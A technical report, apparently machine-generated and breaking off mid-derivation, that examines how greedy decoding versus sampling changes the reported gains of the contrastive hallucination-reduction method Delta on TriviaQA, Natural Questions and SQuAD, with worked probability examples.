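# Evaluating hallucination reduction under sampling: how the decoding strategy changes the measured benefit of inference-time methods

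## What do greedy decoding, sampling and a hallucination score mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, a decoding rule picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The answers are usually fluent but sometimes false, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Some methods for reducing hallucinations change only how the model generates text at run time, not the trained model itself. Their developers usually report the benefit as the difference between the model's scores on a set of questions with and without the method. That difference depends partly on the decoding rule, and on some tests it disappears when the rule changes.

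### From logits to words

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step the model computes one raw score per token, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that are positive and add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

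where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose a model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and has a vocabulary of three tokens: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

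Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it returns Canberra every time. Sampling picks each token at random, weighted by its probability, so about one run in three will name the wrong city, even though the model and the question are the same.

Three common settings make sampling less random. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) formally defines all three. Temperature (T) divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 0.5, the logits in the example become 4, 2 and 0, and Canberra's share rises to 86.7%. At T = 2, it falls to 50.6%. As T nears 0, the top token's share approaches 100% and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

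| Decoding rule | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

Top-k and top-p keep the same two cities here because Canberra and Sydney together hold 91% of the probability, just over the top-p threshold of 0.9. With the flatter distribution in the T = 2 row, top-p at 0.9 would keep all three cities, while top-k at 2 would still drop Melbourne.

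Greedy decoding gives the right answer only when the model's most probable token is the right one. If Canberra and Sydney swapped logits, greedy decoding would return Sydney on every run, and sampling would return Canberra about a quarter of the time. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) writes that high probability means "typical, not correct", because training fits the model to the statistics of a body of text and contains no term that refers to the world.

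### What counts as a hallucination

Here, a hallucination is either a false statement or a claim that the supplied text or image does not support. An example of the first is naming Sydney as Australia's capital. An example of the second is summarising a medical record and adding an allergy the record doesn't mention, even if the patient has that allergy. *Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025), a paper on one method for reducing hallucinations, covers both cases when it refers to outputs that neither the input nor real-world facts support.

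Measuring hallucination in free-flowing text is laborious because someone has to split each answer into claims and check them. As a proxy, many researchers ask short factual questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) count a fluent but incorrect answer as a hallucination. They concede that this definition is narrow but use it because it gives a precise number they can compare across experimental conditions. They also use the same decoding in every condition, so that they can attribute a change in the score to their intervention rather than to a difference in sampling.

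Accuracy, used as a proxy for hallucination, gives "I don't know" the same score of zero as an invented name, although only the invented name is a false statement. Accuracy can therefore fall without any increase in false statements, and a method that teaches a model to abstain may look useless by this measure.

### TriviaQA, Natural Questions and exact match

Two question sets recur in this research. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected the 95,956 question-answer pairs in *TriviaQA* from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions average 14 words and tend to contain several clues. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). The researchers then gathered evidence from web searches and Wikipedia, about six documents per question, and kept only documents that contain the answer string. In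 their own check, only about three in four of these documents actually answered the question. Some descriptions of the dataset give a figure of 650,000, which counts combinations of question, answer and document. Huang and Chen mistakenly give it as the number of question-answer pairs.

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, uses real Google queries of eight words or more that several people had entered within a short period. Annotators saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. They marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer if the page had one. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". The dataset has 307,373 training examples, 7,830 development examples and 7,842 examples in a hidden test set. Only 36% of the examples have a short answer or a plain yes or no.

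Researchers use TriviaQA and Natural Questions in two ways. In the original design, the model reads a supporting document along with the question, while in the open version it gets only the question. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made open versions of both sets by discarding the documents and, for Natural Questions, any answer longer than five tokens. This left test sets of 11,313 questions for TriviaQA and 3,610 for Natural Questions. Their system searched Wikipedia for evidence, whereas Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, made their model answer from memory. Their best model, decoded greedily, scored 51.9 on TriviaQA and 35.2 on Natural Questions.

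*NanoKnow* (2026), a study of a family of small language models called nanochat, found that every model was much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A score on either dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the version used gives the model a document. The version also determines which kind of hallucination the score can measure, because a model that receives no document cannot contradict one.

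The usual score on both sets is exact match. It comes from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension dataset, and it is the percentage of answers that are identical to any one of the accepted references once punctuation and articles are gone. Current scripts also lowercase the text and strip extra spaces. As a formula,

EM = (100 / N) × Σᵢ eᵢ

where N is the number of questions and eᵢ is 1 if the cleaned-up answer to question i equals an accepted reference, and 0 otherwise. TriviaQA widens the list of references with Wikipedia's alternative names for the same person or thing. The rule is old but still in use: *SAGE-QA* (2026), a recent evaluation scheme, computes exact match with the same clean-up.

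Exact match is easy to compute, but it is so strict that it marks some correct answers wrong. On SQuAD, human answers scored only 77.0%, mostly because people included or left out inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 answers that the automatic score had marked wrong on Natural Questions, and judged only 62% of them to be actually wrong. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, such as "April 15" for "April 15th". Another 20 were correct answers missing from the reference list, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when they were asked or which article they referred to. Correcting for these cases raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8.

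An undercount of that size matters less when comparing two ways of running the same model, because much of the error affects both scores. The error does not cancel if a method changes the wording or length of the answers, because the score can then change even though the facts in the answers stay the same. Glazer and colleagues guarded against this by asking for "a single word or phrase" and confirming that their intervention hardly changed the length of the answers.

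### Changing the output without retraining

An inference-time method changes how a trained model generates text without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts these methods into three families: those that rewrite the prompt, those that alter the model's internal activations as it runs, and those that change the decoding step. The third family includes temperature, top-k and top-p, as well as most of the methods relevant to this report.

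Many of those are forms of contrastive decoding. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced it for open-ended writing. They ran a large model and a small one side by side and favoured tokens to which the large model gave much more probability than the small one did, after a plausibility cut-off had removed tokens that the large model itself considered very unlikely. Their reasoning was that small models make the same kinds of mistake as large ones, only more often, so subtracting the small model's preferences should remove some of the mistakes. Later methods often replace the small model with an impaired run of the same model, for instance one that sees the prompt with words hidden or an image with noise added. The general formula is

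new logits = (1 + a) × normal logits − a × impaired logits

where a sets the strength of the correction and a = 0 gives back the unmodified model. Wang and colleagues write it as the normal logits plus a times the difference between normal and impaired, which is the same thing rearranged.

In the Australian example, if an impaired run with the word "capital" hidden gives Canberra and Sydney a logit of 1 each and Melbourne 0, then with a = 1 the new logits are 3, 1 and 0. Canberra's probability rises from 66.5% to 84.4%, so the method gains almost 18 points under sampling but nothing under greedy decoding, where the answer was already Canberra. Halving the temperature of the unmodified model would have raised Canberra's probability slightly more, to 86.7%, without a second run. The formula can also correct a wrong greedy answer. If the normal run gives Sydney a logit of 2 and Canberra 1.5,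 and the impaired run gives them 2 and 0, the new logits are 2 for Sydney and 3 for Canberra, so the greedy answer changes to Canberra.

The main difficulty in judging such methods is that the result can depend on which scores a paper compares. The method and its baseline can each use greedy decoding or sampling, which gives four possible scores. The decoding rule alone can change a score by more than the gain reported for most methods. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on a set of common-sense questions and measured 62.9% accuracy with greedy decoding and 49.5% with top-k sampling. For the chat version of the same model, top-k sampling scored about one point higher than greedy decoding, so no standard correction can be applied afterwards. If a method is tested only against a sampled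 baseline, its gain may come from correcting false information the model has learned or from undoing errors that sampling introduced. Huang and Chen's method, Delta, gains almost 8 points on TriviaQA under sampling and nothing under greedy decoding.

Huang and Chen's abstract reports that gain with the phrase "under-sampling decoding", which means "under sampling decoding", with the next token drawn at random. This differs from the usual machine learning term "undersampling", which means discarding training examples from an over-represented class. Huang and Chen discard no data and do no training.

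## What did the Delta experiment on TriviaQA and Natural Questions show?

Delta is a form of contrastive decoding that compares a model's predictions on the full prompt with its predictions when most of the prompt's tokens are hidden. Huang and Chen tested it on six question sets. For four of them, they report scores with and without Delta under both greedy decoding and sampling, which lets us compare Delta's benefit under the two decoding strategies. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Delta helped only under sampling, and even then it scored below the unmodified model with greedy decoding.

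### How Delta chooses a token

Huang and Chen adapted the idea from visual contrastive decoding, which compares an image-describing model's output for an image with its output for a noisy copy. That kind of noise has no direct counterpart in text, so Delta hides tokens instead. In their example, a prompt asks for the color of a moldy banana. A model given the whole prompt should output "brown", but without the word "moldy", it may fall back on associations from its training and output "yellow". They reason that hiding part of a prompt brings out such unsupported guesses, and that subtracting them should leave a more reliable answer.

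To produce a token, Delta goes through five steps:

1. It replaces a random 70% of the prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops.
2. It runs the model on the full prompt and on the masked prompt, each followed by the answer so far, and gets two sets of logits.
3. It combines the two with the general contrastive formula at a = 0.3, so each new logit is 1.3 times the full-prompt logit minus 0.3 times the masked-prompt logit.
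4. It applies a plausibility cut-off of 0.1, which discards every token whose probability under the full prompt is less than a tenth of the top token's.
5. It picks one of the remaining tokens, either greedily or by sampling.

Suppose the full banana prompt gives brown a logit of 3, yellow 2.5 and green 0.5, while the masked prompt gives them 1, 3 and 1. Ordinary sampling at T = 1 would return brown 59.2% of the time. Green, at 4.9%, is removed because its probability is less than a tenth of brown's, and this alone raises brown to 62.2%. The subtraction then changes brown's logit to 3.6 and yellow's to 2.35, which raises brown to 77.7%. Greedy decoding would return brown with or without these steps.

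Delta changes a greedy choice only when it puts a different token on top, which is harder. Let A be the top token under the full prompt and B another token that survives the cut-off. If z stands for the full-prompt logits and m for the masked-prompt logits, B overtakes A when

0.3 × (m_A − m_B) > 1.3 × (z_A − z_B)

A's margin over B under the masked prompt must therefore be more than 4.3 times its margin under the full prompt. If the full prompt had given yellow 2.5 and brown 2.2, Delta would have corrected the answer, because the masked margin of 2 is more than six times the full margin of 0.3. The inequality does not depend on which token is true, so Delta can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

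### The scores on the two question sets

Huang and Chen ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They kept the mask, the parameter a and the cut-off the same in all main experiments and set the temperature to 1 for the sampled runs. The table gives exact match in percent, with changes computed before rounding.

| Dataset | Decoding | Without Delta | With Delta | Change |
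|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Greedy | 48.27 | 48.13 | −0.14 |
| TriviaQA | Sampling, T = 1 | 35.39 | 43.23 | +7.84 |
| Natural Questions | Greedy | 14.88 | 14.57 | −0.30 |
| Natural Questions | Sampling, T = 1 | 9.25 | 11.80 | +2.55 |

Sampling cost the unmodified model 12.88 points on TriviaQA and 5.62 on Natural Questions. This loss, the greedy score minus the sampled score, is the greedy-sampling gap. Dividing Delta's sampled gain by the gap gives the share that Delta won back:

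TriviaQA: 7.84 / 12.88 = 61%

Natural Questions: 2.55 / 5.62 = 45%

The unmodified model with greedy decoding has the best score on both datasets. It beats sampling with Delta by 5.04 points on TriviaQA and 3.07 on Natural Questions, and it needs only one run of the model per token, while Delta needs two. These results give no reason to use Delta for a user who wants one short factual answer and can choose the decoding rule. A user who has to sample for other reasons would still have scored higher with Delta than without it.

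The percentages compare only totals, so the individual answers would be needed to check whether the questions Delta got right under sampling are the same ones the model gets right with greedy decoding.

The gains under sampling are unlikely to be due to chance. The reported scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 17,944 TriviaQA questions and 3,610 Natural Questions questions, except for Delta's sampled score on Natural Questions, which has what looks like a one-digit misprint. If these counts are right, Delta added 1,407 correct answers on TriviaQA and 92 on Natural Questions under sampling. Under greedy decoding, it got 26 fewer correct answers on TriviaQA and 11 fewer on Natural Questions. The standard error of a single greedy score is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the proportion correct and N is the number of questions. This is about 0.4 points for TriviaQA and 0.6 for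 Natural Questions. Both greedy losses are smaller than that, so they can't be distinguished from no change.

The lack of net change could mean that Delta left nearly every greedy answer alone, or that it corrected many wrong answers and made about as many right ones wrong. The first seems more likely because, by the inequality above, Delta replaces a token only when its masked margin is large, but we can't tell from the scores which happened.

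### On SQuAD the gains survive greedy decoding

The pattern is different on SQuAD, where the model reads a short passage with each question. In version 1.1, the passage always contains the answer. Version 2 adds more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, which the model gets right only by declining to answer. Huang and Chen report exact-match scores on version 2 overall and separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

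| Questions | Greedy | Greedy with Delta | Sampling | Sampling with Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v1.1 | 58.82 | 61.82 | 57.51 | 61.95 |
| SQuAD v2, all | 41.33 | 47.81 | 40.09 | 46.21 |
| SQuAD v2, answerable | 59.08 | 57.47 | 58.22 | 58.62 |
| SQuAD v2, unanswerable | 23.63 | 38.17 | 22.02 | 33.83 |

Under greedy decoding, Delta gained 3.00 points on version 1.1 and 6.48 on version 2. Scores under greedy decoding and sampling differ by only 1.31 points on version 1.1 and 1.24 on version 2, presumably because the model is more certain of what to write when the prompt contains the answer. Delta must have changed the highest-scoring token in a fair number of answers, because its gains are too large to come from undoing the damage done by sampling, and greedy decoding involves no sampling.

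It is less clear whether those changes made the answers truer for version 1.1. Huang and Chen also report F1, which gives partial credit for words an answer shares with the reference. Greedy F1 rose by 1.00 point, from 72.38 to 73.38, while exact match rose by 3.00. An answer that goes from entirely wrong to entirely right adds the same amount to both scores, so the smaller rise in F1 suggests that many of the newly exact answers had already overlapped with the reference, and that Delta trimmed or completed them. Such edits improve the test score but remove few false statements.

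The gain on version 2 comes entirely from unanswerable questions. Scores rose 14.53 points on those questions and fell 1.60 on answerable ones. The two kinds of question are almost equally numerous, since the overall score lies almost exactly halfway between their separate scores, so these changes average out to the overall gain of about 6.5 points. Under sampling, scores rose 11.81 points on unanswerable questions and 0.40 on answerable ones.

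A model that becomes more willing to decline will do better on unanswerable questions and worse on answerable ones, regardless of how well it understands the passage. The systems in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper that introduced SQuAD v2, declined whenever their estimated probability that a question was unanswerable exceeded a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each system. Delta's scores under greedy decoding moved in the directions that a lower threshold would produce.

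The sizes of the two changes suggest that Delta made the model decline mostly where it should. Without Delta, the model failed to decline on 76.4% of the unanswerable questions, and Delta fixed about 19% of those failures. If Delta had made the model decline at the same rate on answerable questions, the score there would have fallen by about 11 points, but it fell by only 1.60. This is the best evidence in the paper for a real reduction in hallucination. Huang and Chen did not test whether a firmer instruction to decline when the passage has no answer would have worked as well.

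### The explanation from lower-scoring tokens

Huang and Chen attribute the results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions to how sampling works. Sampling sometimes draws tokens with low logits, which are more likely to be hallucinations. Delta lowers the logits of hallucinated tokens, so sampling picks them less often. Greedy decoding never draws low-ranked tokens, so Delta has little hallucination to prevent there.

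This account fits the scores, and its first half is hard to dispute. The second half depends on Delta identifying hallucinated tokens. Sharpening, which is any change that shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely, would also make unlikely tokens rarer in sampled answers, without using any information about what is true. Lowering the temperature is the simplest example. The scores on these two datasets do not distinguish Delta's effect from that of sharpening.

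The greedy TriviaQA result is evidence against the idea that Delta selectively suppresses falsehoods. About 52% of the greedy answers failed the exact-match test. Even if many of those were correct answers in the wrong form, a large number must have been false statements that the model ranked first. If Delta suppressed false tokens in particular, it should have displaced some of these and raised the score, but the score fell by a net 26 answers. Delta may still demote false tokens in second or third place, which would not improve greedy decoding, and a = 0.3 may be too weak to displace a false token ranked first. Comparing Delta with equally strong plain sharpening would test this explanation.

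Huang and Chen varied their settings in only one experiment, which bears on this indirectly. They used SQuAD v1.1 with sampling and tried masks of 30%, 50% and 70% with values of a from 0.1 to 0.5. Every combination beat the sampled baseline, and exact match had a standard deviation of only 0.66 points across them. They take this as a sign that Delta is robust, but it is also a little odd, because a fivefold change in the strength of the subtraction ought to matter if the subtraction produces most of the gain. They kept the cut-off at 0.1 throughout and never tried a = 0, which would have left the cut-off acting alone. The cut-off can't account for the greedy gain on SQuAD v1.1, since it never removes the top token, but it could account for some of the extra gain under sampling.

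### Statements that do not match the scores

The paper's text does not match its table of results. Huang and Chen write that a higher sampling temperature "significantly enhanced both baseline and Delta's performance", by 7.84 percent on TriviaQA and 2.55 percent on Natural Questions. In the table, moving from greedy decoding to sampling at T = 1 lowered the baseline's score by 12.88 points on TriviaQA and 5.62 on Natural Questions, and Delta's by 4.90 and 2.77. The 7.84 and 2.55 are the differences between Delta and the baseline when both sample. Huang and Chen also call Delta's progress without sampling "marginal", but Delta scored slightly lower than the baseline in that setting.

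The text also swaps the two gains on unanswerable SQuAD questions. It lists 14.53 points for sampling and 11.81 for greedy decoding, but the table shows the reverse, so Delta helped more under greedy decoding on this measure. The error is easy to overlook because it fits the general claim that Delta helps more under sampling.

The abstract is accurate about the decoding rule for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, though it truncates the gains to 7 and 2 points instead of rounding them to 8 and 3. However, its gain of about 3 points on SQuAD v1.1 is the greedy figure, so Huang and Chen list greedy and sampled gains in one sentence. The abstract omits the greedy results for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so readers cannot tell from it that the larger gain, on TriviaQA, disappears under greedy decoding. Huang and Chen submitted the paper on 9 February 2025, and its public record lists no corrected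 version.

### What the model had in front of it

Huang and Chen state that all four question sets "include contextual information", but they do not print their prompts or say which versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions they used. These details matter because Delta is meant to favor answers that depend on the context. It should do so when the prompt contains a document, because hiding 70% of the tokens removes most of the evidence from the masked run that Delta subtracts. But if the prompt is only a TriviaQA question of about 14 words, the mask leaves about four of them, and the masked run is close to guessing without a question. If such a run hardly distinguishes between the candidate answers, subtracting it multiplies the gaps between their logits by about 1.3, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.77.

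Delta's scores on Natural Questions fit a total of 3,610 questions, the size of Lee and colleagues' open version, which comes without documents. They do not fit the 7,830 development questions in the original dataset. The model therefore probably answered from memory, unless the researchers added their own passages. For TriviaQA, the number of questions doesn't show whether the model had documents, because the hosted copy of Joshi and colleagues' dataset has 17,944 validation questions in both its reading-comprehension version and a matching version without documents.

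Scores from other papers suggest that the TriviaQA prompts had no documents either, though the comparison is loose. In *AdaCAD* (2024), a study of how much models rely on supplied documents versus their own memory, Llama 3 8B scored 83.1 on TriviaQA with one of the decoding methods tested. The model in the Delta experiment, which is newer and the same size, scored 48.3.

Two other results in the Delta paper fit the idea that the method does little without a document. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, supply no passage. Huang and Chen measured small losses on these tests, of 0.25 and 0.29 points, and concluded that Delta is unsuited to questions without context. The losses on TriviaQA and Natural Questions under greedy decoding are about as small. If the model answered those from memory too, the two datasets with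 real gains are the only two of the six that gave it a passage to read.

Even when the model is given documents, a benefit is not guaranteed. Context-aware decoding, the method most similar to Delta, removes the supplied context in its impaired run. *AdaCAD* found that context-aware decoding did well on questions where the document contradicts the model's memory but often scored below greedy decoding on other question sets. Huang and Chen discuss context-aware decoding as related work but do not test it alongside Delta.

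The low baselines also raise doubt about what exact match measured. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee et al., 2025), a paper on another contrastive method, reports greedy scores of 67.0 on TriviaQA and 37.0 on Natural Questions for the same Llama model, compared with 48.3 and 14.9 in the Delta experiment. Its version of exact match must be more lenient than the usual one, because its exact match scores are higher than its F1 scores, which is impossible under the usual definitions. The comparison still suggests that strict matching may have rejected many correct answers from the Delta runs because of their wording. Sampling at T = 1 can add stray words as well as wrong facts, so some of the 12.88-point gap on TriviaQA, and some of what Delta recovered, may reflect differences in format rather than accuracy.

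### The missing comparisons

Huang and Chen tested only one sampling temperature, so they have no results at the lower temperatures many people use for factual questions, where the gap that Delta can close should be smaller. A sampled baseline at T = 0.77 would have been especially useful, because Delta is equivalent to sampling at that temperature when the masked run is uninformative.

Each condition also has only one reported score, with no confidence interval or repeated runs. This hardly matters for the large gains under sampling, because random variation averages out over thousands of questions, but it does matter for small differences, such as the greedy losses or the 0.40-point rise on answerable SQuAD questions under sampling. Delta's greedy scores are partly random because its mask is random, so another draw of masks could turn a loss of 11 answers into a small gain.

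The experiment did not test ordinary sampling with the plausibility cut-off but without the subtraction, which would have been the most informative addition. The sampled baseline used neither component, so the gains of 7.84 and 2.55 points reflect their combined effect. For models that describe images, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributed all of the improvement in free-form text to the cut-off, not the subtraction.

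## Why does sampling lower accuracy, and which methods can win it back?

The expected accuracy of a sampled answer is the total probability the model places on correct answers, while a greedy answer is either right or wrong. This difference causes the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy, and it also determines which methods can close the gap without correcting any of the model's false beliefs.

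### Expected accuracy on one question

Let q(a) be the probability that sampling returns the complete answer a, counting together all wordings that the scorer treats as the same answer. For a question with a set C of correct answers,

sampled accuracy = Σ q(a), summed over the answers a in C

greedy accuracy = 1 if the greedy answer is in C, and 0 otherwise

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) state in *Entropy Regularization* that the expected error of a sampled answer is exactly the probability outside the set of correct answers. Their paper is about training, but one of its examples shows how little a greedy score can reveal about that probability. A question has three possible answers, and the first two are correct. One model gives the answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and another gives them 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4. Greedy decoding is always right with either model, but sampling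 is right 100% of the time with the first and 75% with the second.

For a whole question set, the gap has two parts. The formulas below come from a short derivation made here. Let g be the share of questions that greedy decoding gets right, R the average probability on correct answers for those questions, and W the same average for the questions it gets wrong. Then

sampled accuracy = g × R + (1 − g) × W

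greedy-sampling gap = g × (1 − R) − (1 − g) × W

The first term of the gap is the accuracy that sampling loses by replacing correct greedy answers with wrong ones, and the second is the accuracy it gains by replacing wrong greedy answers with correct ones. Huang and Chen's TriviaQA scores of 48.27% (greedy) and 35.39% (sampled) imply that R is at most 73.3%, which it reaches only if W is zero. So at least a quarter of the model's sampled answers were wrong on the questions it answered correctly with greedy decoding.

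Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, measured the first term by itself. For each of five models and three question sets, including TriviaQA, they picked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0. They asked each question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily for every model, and the smaller models sometimes lost more than 60% of it. But accuracy could only fall, because the selection excluded every question that greedy decoding got wrong and sampling might have got right.

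### A model with accurate probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% are correct. Suppose a calibrated model gives the possible answers to a question probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and only one of them is correct. Greedy decoding picks the most probable answer, which is right with probability max p. Sampling picks answer i with probability pᵢ, and that answer is right with probability pᵢ, so

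greedy accuracy = max p

sampled accuracy = Σᵢ pᵢ²

For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, greedy decoding scores 0.50 and sampling scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

| Probabilities of the possible answers | Greedy | Sampling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| 0.5, and fifty answers at 0.01 each | 50% | 25.5% | 24.5 |
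| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

Sampling can never be more accurate here than choosing the most likely answer, because each pᵢ² is at most pᵢ × max p, and these products add up to max p. The two rules tie only when one answer has all the probability or when all answers with nonzero probability are equally likely. The gap is at most max p × (1 − max p). This limit peaks at 25 points when the top answer has half the probability, and the gap approaches it when the rest is spread thinly over many other answers. The 12.88-point gap on TriviaQA is well within that limit.

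Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, use a more general form of the same starting point, writing the expected accuracy of any sampling rule as the average true probability of the answer it draws. They prove that greedy decoding beats a family of sampling rules if the model meets one of two conditions. The first is that the greedy answer has a large lead in confidence over the answers that sampling draws, and the calibration errors of both are small. Calibration doesn't have to be perfect, because a large enough lead makes up for some error. Three image-and-text models met this condition on a set of questions about charts.

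Chen and colleagues also examined 177 chart questions that one of their models answered correctly with greedy decoding but incorrectly with top-k sampling. In 43.4% of them, the sampled answer was a number off by more than a fifth, and only 2.5% were near-misses with the same meaning as the right answer. At least on that dataset, the losses from sampling were mostly real errors rather than differences in wording.

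### When the right answer is not the most probable

If the second answer in the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 example is the correct one, only sampling ever finds it, 30% of the time.

Any model can get one such question, but sampling wins on average only if the model is miscalibrated in a particular way. Suppose that, over many questions with these three probabilities, the first answer is right 20% of the time, the second 50% and the third 30%. Greedy decoding scores 20%, and sampling scores 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 31%. Always choosing the second answer would score 50%. Because a sampled score is an average over the answers, some fixed choice always does at least as well. Sampling one answer per question at best partly makes up for a bad ranking, and a method that repaired the ranking would do better.

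Sampling has a clearer advantage when a user can draw several answers and recognise a correct one, for example by running a program against tests. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Greedy decoding would give the same wrong answer five times. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) gives conditions under which the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. The main one is that raising the temperature must help hard tasks proportionally more than easy ones, or hurt them less. Without such conditions, the best temperature can fall instead.

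### Answers of several tokens

Small risks add up over a longer answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, sampling produces four correct tokens in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and 20 in a row 12% of the time. Greedy decoding produces them every time, because each is the most probable token. Li and colleagues gave this compounding as a reason why long sampled text drifts off topic. The calculation overstates the harm when other tokens would also have led to a correct answer, for instance by starting it with "the", though exact match scoring ignores only some of those differences.

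Because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, greedy decoding can also miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model is asked "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and gives "John" a probability of 55% as the first token and "Mary" 45%. After "John", it gives "Polidori" 50%, "Keats" 30% and "Milton" 20%. After "Mary", it gives "Shelley" 100%. Greedy decoding picks "John" and then "Polidori", which has a total probability of 27.5%, even though "Mary Shelley" has 45%. The formula max p for greedy accuracy is therefore exact for one-token answers and only an approximation for longer ones.

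Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers at each step and comparing their total probabilities, but it does not necessarily improve accuracy. On the chart questions, Chen and colleagues measured one model's accuracy at 83.1% with greedy decoding, and between 81.0% and 81.4% with beam search that kept three, five and ten partial answers.

### Changes that greedy decoding cannot register

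If a method changes the logits at every step but keeps their order, the greedy answer stays the same, word for word. Greedy decoding picks the same top token at the first step, so the model sees the same text at the second step and picks the same token again, and so on to the end. For example, *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning changes language models, states that any positive temperature leaves greedy output strictly unchanged.

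Sampled accuracy does change, but keeping the order does not determine in which direction. A temperature of 2 keeps the order too, and it makes unlikely tokens more common. What matters is whether the gaps between logits grow or shrink. If a method multiplies every logit by s, which is the same as sampling at T = 1/s, then

probability of the top token = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−s × (z_top − zⱼ))

Every gap z_top − zⱼ is zero or positive, so raising s shrinks every term in the sum except those of tokens tied for the top. The top token's probability therefore rises, an effect called sharpening. When the top token is right, sharpening raises sampled accuracy, up to 100% as s grows.

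Whether it helps on average depends on the questions where the top token is wrong. For one-token answers, a derivation made here gives a simple rule. Let rᵢ be how often answer i is right over many similar questions. As s rises, the probability of answer i changes at the rate qᵢ × (zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ is the average logit weighted by probability. Multiplying by rᵢ and adding up gives

rate of change of sampled accuracy = Cov(r, z)

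This is the covariance between how often an answer is right and its logit, with each answer weighted by its probability. Sharpening helps as long as higher-ranked answers tend to be right more often, even if the top answer is usually wrong. This matters for TriviaQA, where the greedy answer was right on slightly less than half of the questions. In a calibrated model, higher-ranked answers are always right more often. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampled accuracy rises from 38% at T = 1 to 42% at T = 0.5 and 50% in the limit of greedy decoding.

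Mild sharpening can help even when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer has a 40% probability, the right one has 35%, and 25 other answers have 1% each. Halving the temperature nearly eliminates those 25 and raises the right answer's probability to 43%. Sharpening further lowers it, eventually to zero.

For answers of several tokens, the condition has to hold at each step of greedy decoding. In the *Frankenstein* example, "Mary Shelley" is the model's most probable answer, but "John" is the most probable first token, so halving the temperature lowers the chance of "Mary Shelley" from 45% to 40%.

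### Splitting a contrastive method in two

The effect of contrastive decoding depends on how the impaired logits relate to the normal ones. Plot the impaired logit of every token against its normal logit and fit a straight line. If c is the slope of the line and the remainder is each token's distance above or below it, then

impaired logits = c × normal logits + remainder

apart from a constant, which the softmax ignores. Putting this into the general contrastive formula gives

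new logits = (1 + a × (1 − c)) × normal logits − a × remainder

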